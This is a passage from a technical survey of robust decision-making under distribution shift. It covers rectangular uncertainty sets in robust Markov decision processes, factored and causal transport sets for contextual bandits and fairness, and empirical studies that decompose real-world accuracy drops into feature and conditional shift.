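An s-rectangular set is less restrictive. The adversary chooses the transitions for all actions in a state together, but separately for each state. This keeps the link between the two drugs, so the coin toss gets its robust value of one half. Always giving the same drug still has a robust value of 0. The example fits a general result in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the optimal policies for an s-rectangular set may all have to randomise. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that (s, a)-rectangular sets always have an optimal policy without randomisation.

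Neither kind of set can link different states. If one unknown number governs how strongly blood sugar fluctuates in every state, a rectangular set lets that number be high in one state and low in the next. However, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy is strongly NP-hard over general polyhedral sets, which are defined by linear constraints. As *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) explains, this means that unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve the problem in time polynomial in its size and the number of digits of accuracy.

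*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the construction behind such a proof. The process has only one action, so there is only one possible policy. Linear constraints link the unknown transition probabilities of different states, and a very large reward makes the worst-case probabilities approach 0 or 1. Finding the worst case then amounts to solving an integer program. The construction needs many constraints across states, so it does not directly apply to an uncertainty set with a single shared budget.

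An r-rectangular set falls between these extremes. Every row of transition probabilities is a known mixture of r unknown distributions, which may vary independently, so many states can share the same source of uncertainty. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) rewrites policy evaluation for such sets as a smaller decision process with r states and solves it iteratively. But Grand-Clément reports that evaluation is NP-hard even for r = 1.

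The problem's difficulty can depend on the rewards. With r = 1, the next state always follows the same unknown distribution w. If the reward depends on the current state s and the next state s′, the average reward in later steps is the sum of w(s)w(s′)r(s, s′), a quadratic function of w that may be non-convex. Minimising such functions is NP-hard in general. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, the average is linear in w, so this difficulty does not arise.

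### Cliff walking and sepsis

Singh and colleagues tested their rectangular sets on two simulated problems. In the first, an agent moves at random on a 6 × 6 grid with a cliff along one edge. It receives a reward of −1 per step and −100 for falling off the cliff. The agent sometimes slips towards the cliff, and the probability of slipping may differ between environments. A second state feature is pure noise. RISe allows only the movement to shift, while the joint set also allows the noise to shift.

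The second problem uses a sepsis treatment simulator with 1,440 states. Each state records four vital signs and whether the patient has diabetes. The reward is 1 for discharge from intensive care and −1 for death. RISe allows only the blood sugar dynamics to shift, while the joint set allows everything to shift.

| Estimated value | Cliff, α = 0.8 | Cliff, α = 0.4 | Sepsis, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
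| No shift | −1136 | −1136 | −0.037 |
| Joint set | −1222 | −1448 | −0.939 |
| RISe | −1191 | −1416 | −0.662 |

For the same α, RISe's set lies inside the joint set, so its exact robust value cannot be lower than the joint set's. The experiments therefore measure only how much higher it is. On the grid, the difference is about 31 at α = 0.8, over a third of the joint set's drop, and about 32 at α = 0.4, only a tenth of the drop. Singh and colleagues did not compare these estimates with the policies' actual values in shifted environments.

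Ignoring discounting, the sepsis values correspond to death rates of about 52% (−0.037), 97% (−0.939) and 83% (−0.662). A cap of 1.25 can change the estimates this much because, under rectangularity, it applies again at every step. Over 20 steps, a course of illness can become about 87 times (1.25²⁰) as likely as in training. A hospital would probably reject the policy under either estimate, so an evaluator who wants a useful answer has to account for the number of steps when choosing α.

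*Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) presents the same experiments without the causal graph. An expert names the features whose distribution may shift and assumes that the rest of the environment stays the same. As motivation, Singh and colleagues report that only 4 of 28 features shifted between loans made before 2006 and later ones.

They also add guarantees that the 2021 paper lacked. Solving the DRO problems multiplies the cost of each pass by only log|S|, where |S| is the number of states. For KL sets, with n observed transitions from every pair of state and action, the error in the robust value is of order

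γ|S|/((1 − γ)²√n)

times the largest reward, up to logarithmic factors. This shows that the estimate converges, but it is far too loose for planning a study. With 1,440 states and γ = 0.9, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes over a trillion transitions per pair, even ignoring constants. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on |S| is not optimal.

### Separate budgets for contexts and rewards

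The context-only set assumes that patients respond to treatment in the same way everywhere. Mu and colleagues drop this assumption without going back to a joint ball. Their uncertainty set has a KL radius ρ_x for the distribution of contexts and another radius ρ_r for the distribution of rewards given each context and action. The worst case splits into two steps. For each context x and action a, the evaluator computes the robust reward

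q(x, a) = sup over λ > 0 of −λ log E_P[exp(−Y/λ) | x, a] − λρ_r,

and then applies the same formula to the contexts, with the policy's average of q(x, a) in place of Y and ρ_x in place of ρ_r. Each step is a convex problem in one variable. Learning a policy is generally not convex, so they use gradient ascent with several restarts.

The KL divergence between two joint distributions is the divergence between their context distributions plus the average divergence between their reward distributions given the context. A joint ball of radius ρ_x + ρ_r therefore contains the whole factored set. It also contains environments where only the reward distribution shifts, by the full ρ_x + ρ_r, and these dominate the worst case when rewards are binary. Separate radii exclude these environments, but the user has to choose both.

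When learning a policy, the context radius matters only if the policy class is restricted. If the learner can choose any action in any context, the best action in context x is the one with the largest q(x, a), whatever the mix of contexts. This matches the earlier result for predictors. Restrictions are common. For example, a hospital may want a policy simple enough to explain, or may not have recorded every relevant feature.

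Mu and colleagues tested linear policies on simulated data, on image classification recast as a bandit problem, and on a trial of letters that encouraged people in Michigan to vote. In the image data, two groups made up 70% and 30% of the training cases but 15% and 85% of the test cases. For the voting test, they chose training and test cities with very different populations. The factored method did better than the joint ball in all three tests, but it did worse than ordinary learning when the simulated test population was nearly the same as in training. The voting test also subtracted 0.09 from the reward for each letter, to account for its cost. This meant the rewards were no longer binary, so the ranking result does not fully explain why the joint ball did poorly there.

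*Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers an evaluator who knows the new distribution of contexts but has few records of some contexts and actions that will become common. An adversary chooses the rewards, which must match certain averages in the training data. The predictions follow the data where records are plentiful and move towards a default guess where they are scarce. The method outperformed its competitors in over 90% of 360 tests in which only the policy changed, and in over 72% of the tests in which contexts changed too. The default guess largely determines the estimate for cases with the least data, so it should be chosen as carefully as the radius of an uncertainty set.

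### Intervals around causal equations

A KL ball around the contexts can still contain impossible populations. Avery and colleagues use a causal graph to restrict it further. In their additive equations, the coefficients, the intercepts, and the mean and spread of the noise each have a lower and an upper limit. They find the limits by fitting the equations separately to data from different sources, such as cities, and taking the smallest and largest value of each coefficient.

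Only mechanisms that appear to vary get such intervals. To detect them, Avery and colleagues pool two data sets, add a label B that records where each case came from, and test whether a variable is independent of B given its direct causes. If it is, they treat its mechanism as fixed. With little data, the test can miss a real shift, and the uncertainty set then excludes that shift. The evaluator also cannot test the outcome's mechanism at a new site that has no recorded outcomes.

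The worst case involves products of unknown coefficients and unknown variables. Avery and colleagues replace each product with a new variable that has its own limits, which lets standard optimisation software solve the problem. For binary variables, the method replaces the S-shaped curve of their probabilities with three straight lines and uses mixed-integer programming, which can take exponential time. The middle line runs from a probability of 0.05 at log-odds of −3 to 0.95 at 3, and differs from the curve by up to 0.09.

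To learn a policy, they first find the worst equations and then choose the best actions for them. This order works because they assume that every mechanism can be at its worst at the same time, under every action. This assumption is the bandit counterpart of (s, a)-rectangularity, and it would fail for the two drugs and two strains.

On synthetic data and the Michigan voting data, the method's worst-case estimates were closer to the true worst case than those of the joint and factored KL sets. For the voting data, the true worst case was taken to be the city with the lowest value. The method's advantage was smaller for learning. The factored KL method did not converge on the synthetic data, and with a little added noise neither KL method converged, even with unlimited restarts. Both converged on the voting data, where the causal method did no better. Avery and colleagues conclude that the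 causal structure was not needed to find a good policy there. The method also depends on knowing each uncertain variable's direct causes, and its estimates became more variable as the graph contained more wrong edges.

### Transport sets and how much data they need

Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, keep the separate budgets of Mu and colleagues but replace the KL balls with transport balls. The user chooses the cost of moving a patient from one context to another, so a clinically serious change can cost more than a harmless one. The robust reward becomes

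q(x, a) = sup over λ ≥ 0 of E_P[inf over z of {z + λc(Y, z)} | x, a] − λρ_r,

where c is the cost of changing a reward. A formula of the same form handles the contexts. There are finitely many contexts and actions, and the learner subtracts a safety margin from each estimated q(x, a) that grows as the records for that pair become scarcer. If the policy class is unrestricted, the solution is the action with the largest result in each context. If linear constraints restrict the policy, the solution comes from a linear program.

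Earlier guarantees for factored sets required data on every combination of context and action, even useless treatments. Luong and colleagues show that the regret is at most of order

D · C · √(log(number of contexts × number of actions)/n),

where D is the range of the rewards and the logarithm also depends on the desired confidence. C measures how well the records cover the best robust policy. If that policy picks action a\*(x) in context x, then

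C = sup over permitted Q of the sum over x of Q(x)/√(P(x) · P(a\*(x) | x)).

They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

In the coin-toss example, C is 1.90 if the age mix cannot change and 2.21 if the share of old patients can rise to 40%. Because the bound depends on C/√n, protecting against this shift requires about 36% more data for the same guarantee. If the old policy had given the best treatment to only 5% of patients in each age group instead of half, the same guarantee would require ten times as much data. A treatment that the best policy never uses does not affect C. But C is infinite if some context never occurs in the records, because a transport ball can always move a little probability to that context. So if the set includes patients over ninety, the guarantee requires records of such patients.

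In simulations with more than four million records, the regret shrank almost exactly as predicted. On click data from three of a fashion retailer's campaigns, the method's estimated click rates were 1.80% to 2.16%, compared with 1.73% to 2.13% for an earlier factored transport method and 0.61% to 0.94% for a joint KL ball. Luong and colleagues split each campaign's records at random into training and test sets, so this comparison does not measure robustness to shift.

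A stroke trial provides a better test. It randomised 19,435 patients to six combinations of aspirin and heparin, and the reward is 1 if a patient was alive and independent after six months. Luong and colleagues sorted patients into four contexts by age and consciousness and held out four countries, with 2,002 patients, for testing. They limited how often the policy could prescribe heparin, so the context radius could affect the choice. Their policy's estimated success rate was 43.4%, compared with 35.8% for the joint KL ball and 36.3% for the same learner with both radii set to zero. The 90% interval for the gain over the zero-radius version is 1.2 to 11.5 percentage points. This interval reflects variation among hospitals within the four test countries, but not among countries.

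The gain probably comes from the context set. The reward set had a radius of 0.05 and a transport cost equal to the absolute change in reward, so the formula subtracts 0.05 from every average reward, down to a minimum of 0. Subtracting the same amount everywhere cannot change which policy is best, except where the learner cuts estimates off at zero. The context set had a radius of 0.293, which came from the training countries alone. The test countries' patient mixes were at total variation distances of 0.031 to 0.187 from the training mix. With transport costs of at most 1, the transport distance cannot exceed the total variation distance, so all four mixes lay well inside the context set.

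## Small perturbations passed through a causal model, 2021–2026

An adversary limited by a norm ball or a transport ball can make a patient ten years older without changing their blood pressure. In a causal model, changing one variable also changes the variables that depend on it. Since 2021, researchers have built uncertainty sets that keep perturbations small but let their effects spread to dependent variables. Unlike intersection sets, which only reweight the training data, these sets can contain cases that nobody has recorded. But most of them require the causal model's equations, not just its graph.

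### Counterfactual neighbourhoods

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2022) studies advice to people whom a classifier has turned down, such as how much more to save to get a loan. An applicant's working hours may change slightly while they save, and the advice should still work, so it should hold for a whole set of people similar to the applicant.

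In the causal model, each feature of a person is X_i = f_i(direct causes, U_i), where the noise U_i represents everything about the person that the model leaves out. A perturbation adds a small amount Δ_i to each equation and leaves U_i unchanged. The counterfactual neighbourhood contains every result of such a perturbation with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε.

Their example has income X₁ and savings X₂ = X₁ + U₂. Adding Δ₁ to income also adds Δ₁ to savings, so the person moves from (x₁, x₂) to

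(x₁ + Δ₁, x₂ + Δ₁ + Δ₂).

Suppose a classifier uses the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In an ordinary norm ball the score changes by w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂, which is at most ε√(w₁² + w₂²). In the counterfactual neighbourhood it changes by (w₁ + w₂)Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂, which is at most ε√((w₁ + w₂)² + w₂²).

| Largest change in the score | Norm ball | Counterfactual neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Income minus savings, weights (1, −1) | √2·ε ≈ 1.41ε | ε |
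| Income plus savings, weights (1, 1) | √2·ε ≈ 1.41ε | √5·ε ≈ 2.24ε |

A change in income cancels out of the difference but counts twice in the sum. Causal knowledge therefore doesn't always make the set less conservative. In this example, the equations shear the disc of radius ε into an ellipse of the same area, which extends 1.62ε from its center in a direction where income and savings rise together and 0.62ε at right angles to that. The volume stays the same in every additive-noise model, where each variable is a function of its direct causes plus its own noise.

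If every training case may move within its own neighbourhood, the robust risk is the objective of adversarial training, except that each perturbation is passed through the causal model. For a linear score, the formula above gives the worst case. A bank that lends when income plus savings reach b can therefore give robust advice by planning for a threshold of b + √5·ε, and any existing method for finding advice still works. For a neural network, gradient ascent may miss the worst case, as in ordinary adversarial training.

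Ordinary advice recommends the easiest change that gets the applicant a loan, which usually takes them exactly to the decision boundary. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove under mild conditions that such advice then fails for some applicant in the ε-neighbourhood, however small ε is. On five data sets, perturbations of between a millionth and a hundredth of a standard deviation were enough to invalidate it. For linear classifiers, the robust advice they propose withstood every attack within the chosen ε, up to half a standard deviation. For neural networks it held at 0.01 standard deviations but sometimes failed at 0.1, which in the census data corresponds to 1.36 years of age.

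### Transport plans that respect a causal model

A learner may prefer to limit the average size of the changes, as a transport ball does. A transport plan pairs each case X under P with a case X′ under Q, and the ordinary distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. Causal versions of the distance forbid some of the plans:

- **Adapted transport** puts causes before effects and lets the new value X′_i depend on the original values only up to X_i, not on later ones.
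- **Graph-respecting transport**, which Cheridito and Eckstein introduced in *Optimal transport and Wasserstein distances for causal models*, lets X′_i depend only on X_i, the old and new values of its direct causes, and fresh randomness. The same must hold when the plan runs from Q back to P.
- **Structural transport**, from *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, requires Q to obey the same equations as P and moves each noise variable independently of the others.

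Each restriction rules out plans that the previous one allows. The distance from P to a given Q is found by minimising over the allowed plans, so allowing fewer plans cannot reduce it. At a fixed radius, the structural ball therefore lies inside the graph-respecting ball, which lies inside the adapted ball, which lies inside the ordinary ball. Removing an arrow from the graph adds an assumption, as it does in a selection diagram, and this also rules out plans and shrinks the graph-respecting ball.

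The nesting holds only if all the balls use the same cost. If everyone's income rises by 1 and this causes savings to rise by 1, the Euclidean distance is √2 in features but 1 in noise. The shift is therefore inside a structural ball of radius 1 with a noise cost but outside an ordinary ball of radius 1 with a feature cost. For the same reason, the counterfactual neighbourhood can extend beyond the norm ball.

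### A small move that destroys a prediction

Restricting the transport plans can matter even when the shift is small. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* gives an example in which X is h or −h with equal probability, and Y is 1 if X is positive and −1 if it is negative. We can think of X as a blood marker and Y as an outcome that it predicts perfectly. If every marker moves to 0 and the outcomes stay the same, the average move is only h, but the marker becomes useless and the best predictor has a squared error of 1. An ordinary transport ball of radius h contains this shifted distribution, however small h is.

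In graph-respecting transport, the two distributions stay far apart even for tiny h. The plan has to draw the new outcome from its distribution given the new marker, which is a fair coin whatever the old marker was. The new outcome differs from the old one by 2 half of the time, so the distance is close to 1. The paper proves that the smallest loss a predictor can achieve using only the direct causes changes continuously with this distance, provided the loss is convex in the prediction and does not change too steeply with the outcome.

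It also proves that, for distributions on a bounded space that share the graph, the graph-respecting distance is at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence. A small KL ball restricted to such distributions therefore fits inside a small graph-respecting ball. The blood marker example is consistent with this bound, because a marker of 0 never occurred in training and the divergence is therefore infinite.

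In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers drew 10,000 records from a random linear model with ten variables, trained several generative models on them, and used each model's synthetic data to fit a regression on the direct causes. They then changed the mechanism of one variable at a time. The regression's worst-case error was clearly lower when the generator followed the causal graph than when it was a standard one. However, the researchers gave the generator the true graph, which a learner with real data would first have to find.

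Cheridito and Eckstein show that graph-respecting distances can violate the triangle inequality. A learner who knows the sampling error and the likely size of the shift therefore cannot simply add the two to get a radius that covers both.

### From features to independent noise

Structural transport is easier to work with because it lets the learner change variables. In an additive-noise model, U_i = X_i − f_i(direct causes), so a record and its noise values determine each other. The structural transport paper proves that the structural ball is the image of a ball around the independent noise distributions. The learner can therefore design the uncertainty set in noise space, one variable at a time, and then map it back to features.

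The paper assumes that the p-th power of the cost is a sum of separate costs, one for each noise variable. The cheapest structural plan then moves each noise variable in its own cheapest way, and

W(P, Q)^p = W(U₁, U₁′)^p + … + W(U_n, U_n′)^p.

For example, a shift of 0.3 in one noise variable and 0.4 in another gives a W₂ distance of 0.5. No ordinary transport plan gives a smaller distance, because every plan for all the variables contains a plan for each noise variable, whose distance is at least the minimum for that variable. The ordinary and structural distances are therefore equal if Q obeys the equations. The structural ball is smaller because it excludes every distribution that breaks the equations or makes the noise variables dependent. Like the set of Singh and colleagues, it is the intersection of a set of interventions with a ball, but it uses a transport ball and lets all the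 noise distributions shift.

When the cost does not split up like this, or when noise values from a finite sample are not exactly independent, the restriction on plans does matter. The paper replaces it with a penalty. Over all ordinary plans π it minimises

E_π[cost^p] + κ · KL(π‖π_⊗),

where π_⊗ moves each noise variable exactly as π does but independently of the others. A plan that already treats them independently pays no penalty. As κ goes to infinity the result approaches the structural distance, and as κ goes to 0 it approaches the ordinary one.

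The penalty is a convex function of the plan (its negative entropy) minus another convex function (the sum of the negative entropies of its parts), so the learner can use an iterative method called difference-of-convex programming. At each step, the learner replaces the subtracted function with its linear approximation at the current plan. This leaves an ordinary transport problem with an entropy term, which the Sinkhorn algorithm solves by rescaling the plan until its marginals match P and Q. In general, such steps never make the objective worse, but they may stop at a suboptimal plan.

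The method as described also needs a table with an entry for every combination of old and new noise values. With 100 records on each side and three variables, that is 100⁶, or a trillion entries. More fundamentally, the algorithm computes the distance between two given distributions, whereas DRO requires finding the worst distribution in a ball. The paper does not prove strong duality for the structural robust risk and leaves that to future work.

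### A radius that does not depend on dimension

One reason to use a ball is that the training sample only approximates P, so the ball should be large enough to contain P with high probability. For ordinary transport, the radius needed shrinks like N^(−1/d) with N records and d variables when d exceeds 2p. With ten variables, halving the radius requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data.

The structural approach estimates each noise distribution separately and multiplies them together. In effect, it adds artificial people who combine one person's income noise with another's savings noise. Because each noise distribution is one-dimensional, the radius shrinks like N^(−1/(2p)), whatever the number of variables. Halving it takes four times as much data for p = 1 and sixteen times for p = 2. Either radius covers only sampling error, so a learner who expects a real shift needs a larger one.

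Recombining people in this way is valid only if the noise variables are independent, which rules out hidden confounding. If parents' unrecorded wealth raises both income and savings, the noise values are correlated, and the recombined population will contain too many people with high incomes and low savings. The equations also have to be invertible. A yes-or-no outcome such as recovery does not usually determine its noise value, so the theory does not directly cover much of the medical data in earlier examples.

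Errors in the equations can also make the learner underestimate the worst change. If the learner believes that savings rise by 1 for each unit of income, but they really rise by 3, the worst change in the score of income minus savings is √5·ε instead of the expected ε. The structural transport paper proves that the penalised distance converges to the right value as the estimated equations converge to the true ones. It gives no rate, so the learner can't use this result to work out how much to enlarge the ball for a given error.

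### How much the equations narrow the set

The same paper compares graph-respecting and structural balls in a simulation with age A and education E = aA + U_E, where both noise variables are standard normal. With two variables and an arrow between them, graph-respecting transport is the same as adapted transport. The graph-respecting ball allows the relationship between age and education to change, while the structural ball keeps the coefficient a fixed.

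| Excess worst-case loss of the graph-only set | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute sum of A and E | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Absolute difference | 2.7% | 6.4% | 10.0% | 13.6% |
| Squared difference | 5.5% | 12.9% | 22.0% | 29.6% |

Whether the equations help depends heavily on the loss, as it did for income and savings. The percentages are rough because no direct method exists for the graph-respecting distance, so the researchers generated 10,000 distributions for each set and took the worst one they found. The true worst case of either set could be higher. The simulation also involves no model training or shifted test data, so it measures how conservative the sets are, not whether the smaller one gives better predictions.

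### A dual formula and a causal penalty

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) keeps ordinary transport plans and builds the causal model into the transport cost instead. The goal is individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. The cost of changing a sensitive attribute such as gender is zero, and the cost of any other change equals that of the change in noise that produces it.

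In their example, gender G is 1 for men and 0 for women, education is E = G + U_E, and income is G + 2E + U_I, all on standardised scales. A man with education 1 and income 1 has noise values U_E = 0 and U_I = −2. His "twin", the same person with the other gender, has education 0 and income −2. Their absolute differences in education and income sum to 4, which would make the two look very different, but their causal distance is zero.

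Standard duality theorems for transport balls often require that only identical cases have distance zero, so Ehyaei and colleagues prove a new one. For a radius δ, the robust risk is

inf over λ ≥ 0 of λδ^p + E_P[sup over twins v′ and perturbations Δ of {loss after Δ − λ · cost(Δ)}].

For each person, the adversary first picks the worst twin and then perturbs the other features. Only the perturbation counts toward the radius, so even at radius zero, the robust risk is the average of each person's worst loss over all twins, which can exceed the ordinary risk.

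For a linear causal model and several common losses, the formula simplifies further. Let M be the matrix that turns noise into features. Without sensitive attributes, the robust risk of a linear regression with coefficients θ under squared loss is

(√E[r²] + δ‖Mᵀθ‖)²,

where r is the residual and δ limits the root mean squared move. This is the formula for the ordinary W₂ ball with Mᵀθ in place of θ. For income and savings, Mᵀθ is (θ₁ + θ₂, θ₂), and its first entry is the total effect of an income change on the prediction, both directly and through savings. The penalty thus applies to total effects. With E[r²] = 1 and δ = 0.1, the ordinary ball gives a robust risk of 1.30 for coefficients (1, 1) and for (1, −1). The causal cost gives 1.50 for the first pair and 1.21 for the second.

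For nonlinear models with smooth equations and losses, they replace the penalty with a gradient term whose error is of order δ². They also bound the excess robust risk when the learner has to estimate the cost. The bound shrinks like 1/√N only if the estimated cost converges at least that fast. If the estimate converges like N^(−1/4), so does the bound.

Ehyaei and colleagues tested their method with logistic regression on census data, criminal records and synthetic data, using 100 random seeds. They measured the share of people for whom some similar person, within a causal distance of 0.05 or 0.01, would be classified differently. Their method had the smallest share in every setting, with slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training. However, they had fitted linear equations for the two real data sets, and the fairness measure depends on the same causal distance as the training. The results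 are therefore good evidence that the optimisation works, but weaker evidence that the people it treats alike are in fact similar. The tests did not include a shifted population.

The causal cost does not solve the fixed-label problem of ordinary transport balls. Perturbing one of an applicant's features can change the others, but the applicant keeps the recorded label.

### Learning the transport cost from several environments

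Without equations, a learner may still know that some features have a more stable relation to the outcome than others. In 2021, Liu, Shen and colleagues, in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, used several training environments to learn a transport cost

c(x, x′) = Σᵢ wᵢ²(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²,

where every weight wᵢ is at least 1 and the smallest is exactly 1. If a stable feature has a weight of 10, moving it by one unit costs 100 times as much as moving a feature of weight 1. The ball therefore lies inside the unweighted one. Perturbations do not spread from one feature to another, but the adversary spends most of its budget on unstable features.

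Liu and colleagues respond differently to the problem of fixed labels. They point out that when a stable feature changes, the outcome should change with it, but the learner does not know the new outcome. They therefore penalize changes to stable features heavily instead of trying to predict their effect.

Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the weights fixed and fits the model to perturbed inputs using the method of Sinha and colleagues. The second holds the model fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss across environments plus a multiple of the largest gap in loss between any two environments. The gradient for the weights is approximate because the weights affect the loss only through the perturbed inputs and the model trained on them.

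In one simulation, half of the ten features were effects of the outcome, and their noise varied between environments. From the first training environment to the most distant test environment, error rose from 0.28 to 0.82 with ordinary training, from 0.28 to 1.16 with an unweighted transport ball, and from 0.32 to 0.46 with the learned cost. In a simpler example that explains the difference, the unweighted ball shrinks the coefficients of stable and unstable features alike as the radius grows, whereas the learned cost mainly shrinks those of the unstable ones.

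The results on images were much weaker. The task was to classify coloured digits, with the relation between colour and label reversed in the test data. Accuracy was 8.5% for ordinary training, 48% for the unweighted ball and 57% for the learned cost, compared with 50% for guessing. Because 20% of the labels were random errors, a perfect digit classifier would have reached 80%. For house prices, the models were trained on houses built from 1900 to 1919. Those using the learned cost did better on houses from later periods, but slightly worse than some competitors on houses from the training period.

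The method's basic assumption is that the unstable features add no information about the expected outcome once the stable ones are known. This fails when an unstable feature is an effect of the outcome, as in the simulation above. The method still did well there, which suggests that it can work without the assumption, but the theory does not explain why. The learned cost also protects any feature that was stable in every training environment, even if that feature's relation to the outcome changes later. The search for invariant features has the same weakness.

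### Shifting the noise and the equations of whole models

Recent work uses transport sets to compare causal models. A causal abstraction is a map from a detailed model, such as one of individual cells, to a coarser one, such as a model of organs. Intervening on the detailed model and then mapping the result should give the same distribution as mapping first and then making the corresponding intervention on the coarse model. An abstraction that works for one noise distribution may fail for another.

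Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, therefore put a W₂ ball around the estimated noise distribution of each model. The uncertainty set contains every pair of distributions from the two balls, and the equations stay fixed. With both radii at zero, the learner fits an abstraction for the estimated noise alone. As the radii grow, the abstraction must work for more noise distributions, and in the limit for all of them. Unlike the structural ball, these balls allow the noise variables within a model to become dependent, as they would if a hidden common cause appeared. This protects against more shifts, but the radius is no longer dimension-free and again shrinks like N^(−1/d) for d above 2.

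The equations may also differ at a new site. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trusted model of the source population and a selection diagram that marks which mechanisms may differ in the target. Its uncertainty set allows bounded changes to those mechanisms and to the noise. Like an intersection set, it limits both where a shift may occur and how large it may be, but it can include changes in how a variable responds to its causes. For example, if an extra unit of income raises savings by 1 in the source and this coefficient may change by up to 0.3, the effect in the target lies between 0.7 and 1.3.

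For linear additive-noise models, they derive such intervals for the effects of interventions in the target population. An interval can exist even when the selection diagram gives no exact formula for the effect or there are no data from the target. The interval is tighter if the user can state the direction and size of the expected change. In their tests, it was several times tighter wherever the intervals with and without this information were both informative. In all their benchmarks, the interval contained the true effect when the radius was as large as the actual shift required. Without data from the target, the user has to judge that radius from other evidence.

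## Which shifts occur in real data and how large a set should be, 2023–2026

A learner who chooses an uncertainty set has to guess which parts of the distribution will change and by how much. Since 2023, several groups have instead measured how real populations differ, mostly in census, medical and survey data. They found that the relation between the recorded features and the outcome often changes, but an intersection set over the features holds that relation fixed.

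### Splitting a drop in accuracy into two parts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built a testbed called WhyShift from five data sets. Three come from a large US census survey, one records traffic accidents and one records taxi rides. For each pair of populations, they trained a model on one and tested it on the other, then split the drop in accuracy into the part due to a different mix of features X and the part due to a different distribution of the outcome Y given X.

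The split uses a method by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Let μ_P(x) be the model's expected loss at x when outcomes follow P(Y | X), and μ_Q(x) the same for Q. The two can be compared only at feature values that occur in both populations. The method therefore defines a shared distribution S with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is small wherever p or q is small. The rise in expected loss is the sum of three terms:

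(E_S[μ_P] − E_P[μ_P]) + (E_S[μ_Q] − E_S[μ_P]) + (E_Q[μ_Q] − E_S[μ_Q]).

The middle term compares the same features under two outcome distributions, so it measures conditional shift. The outer terms measure the change in the feature distribution.

Suppose the classifier from the running example moves to a hospital where 40% of patients are old and the new strain has raised the error rate among them from 50% to 80%. The overall error rate rises from 0.18 to 0.38. The shared distribution S has 28% old patients, and the classifier's error rate on it is 0.212 with the old strain and 0.296 with the new one. Conditional shift therefore accounts for 0.084 of the rise and the age mix for the other 0.116. These shares depend on the choice of S. The conditional part would be 0.06 with the training hospital's age mix in place of S, and 0.12 with the new hospital's.

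Liu and colleagues selected seven pairs to cover a range of shifts. The drops below are for their best boosted-tree model (XGBoost).

| Training → test population | Prediction task | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Recent change of address | 8.3 | 82% |
| New York City → Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% |
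| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
| California → Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 | 60% |
| New York, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |
| Younger → older Californians | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last pair artificially by resampling Californians by age, because they found hardly any natural shifts in which changes in the feature mix dominated, apart from shifts over time.

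Liu and colleagues attribute most of the damage to conditional shift in 80% of 169 pairs, or 87% by another count in the same paper. They describe the 169 as pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, but 169 is also the total number of pairs in their six natural settings, including the New York pair, which has a drop of 6.4, so the exact share is uncertain. The share may also be quite different for hospitals, since 153 of the pairs come from the census survey. Liu and colleagues expect strong conditional shifts to be rarer in images and text, because people assign those labels from the input itself.

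### A missing variable

As in the earlier examples of hidden severity and fever, P(Y | X) can change even when the mechanism of the outcome does not.

The Puerto Rico pair seems to involve a cause that the original features left out. Liu and colleagues found that the people whose predicted income differed most between a model fitted to California and one fitted to Puerto Rico were mainly college graduates in management, business, education and similar jobs. Such jobs depend on communication, and most Puerto Ricans speak Spanish, so the researchers added a feature for English proficiency from the census records. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota.

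The choice of variables can therefore matter more than the radius of an intersection set. A set that allows shifts in age, education and occupation, but holds P(Y | X) fixed without recording language, excludes Puerto Rico at every radius. Adding language to the shifting variables may bring Puerto Rico inside a set of moderate size.

Enlarging the set cannot make up for the missing variable. In the hospital example, an age-only set that allows 70% old patients gives a robust risk of 0.38, which matches the error rate at the hospital with the new strain only by coincidence. The learner would be choosing a classifier for a hospital where most patients are old, rather than for one where old patients respond differently.

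### Robust training on measured shifts

Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, each with 200 configurations per pair, and chose among configurations using held-out data from the training population. DRO methods did well on the Hawaii, Bogotá and older-Californian tests and poorly on the other four, although a joint divergence ball contains conditional shifts. Their results did not follow the type of shift. Tree ensembles had competitive accuracy in six of the seven tests, but they lost about as much accuracy as other methods when applied to a new population, so their advantage probably came from fitting the training population better.

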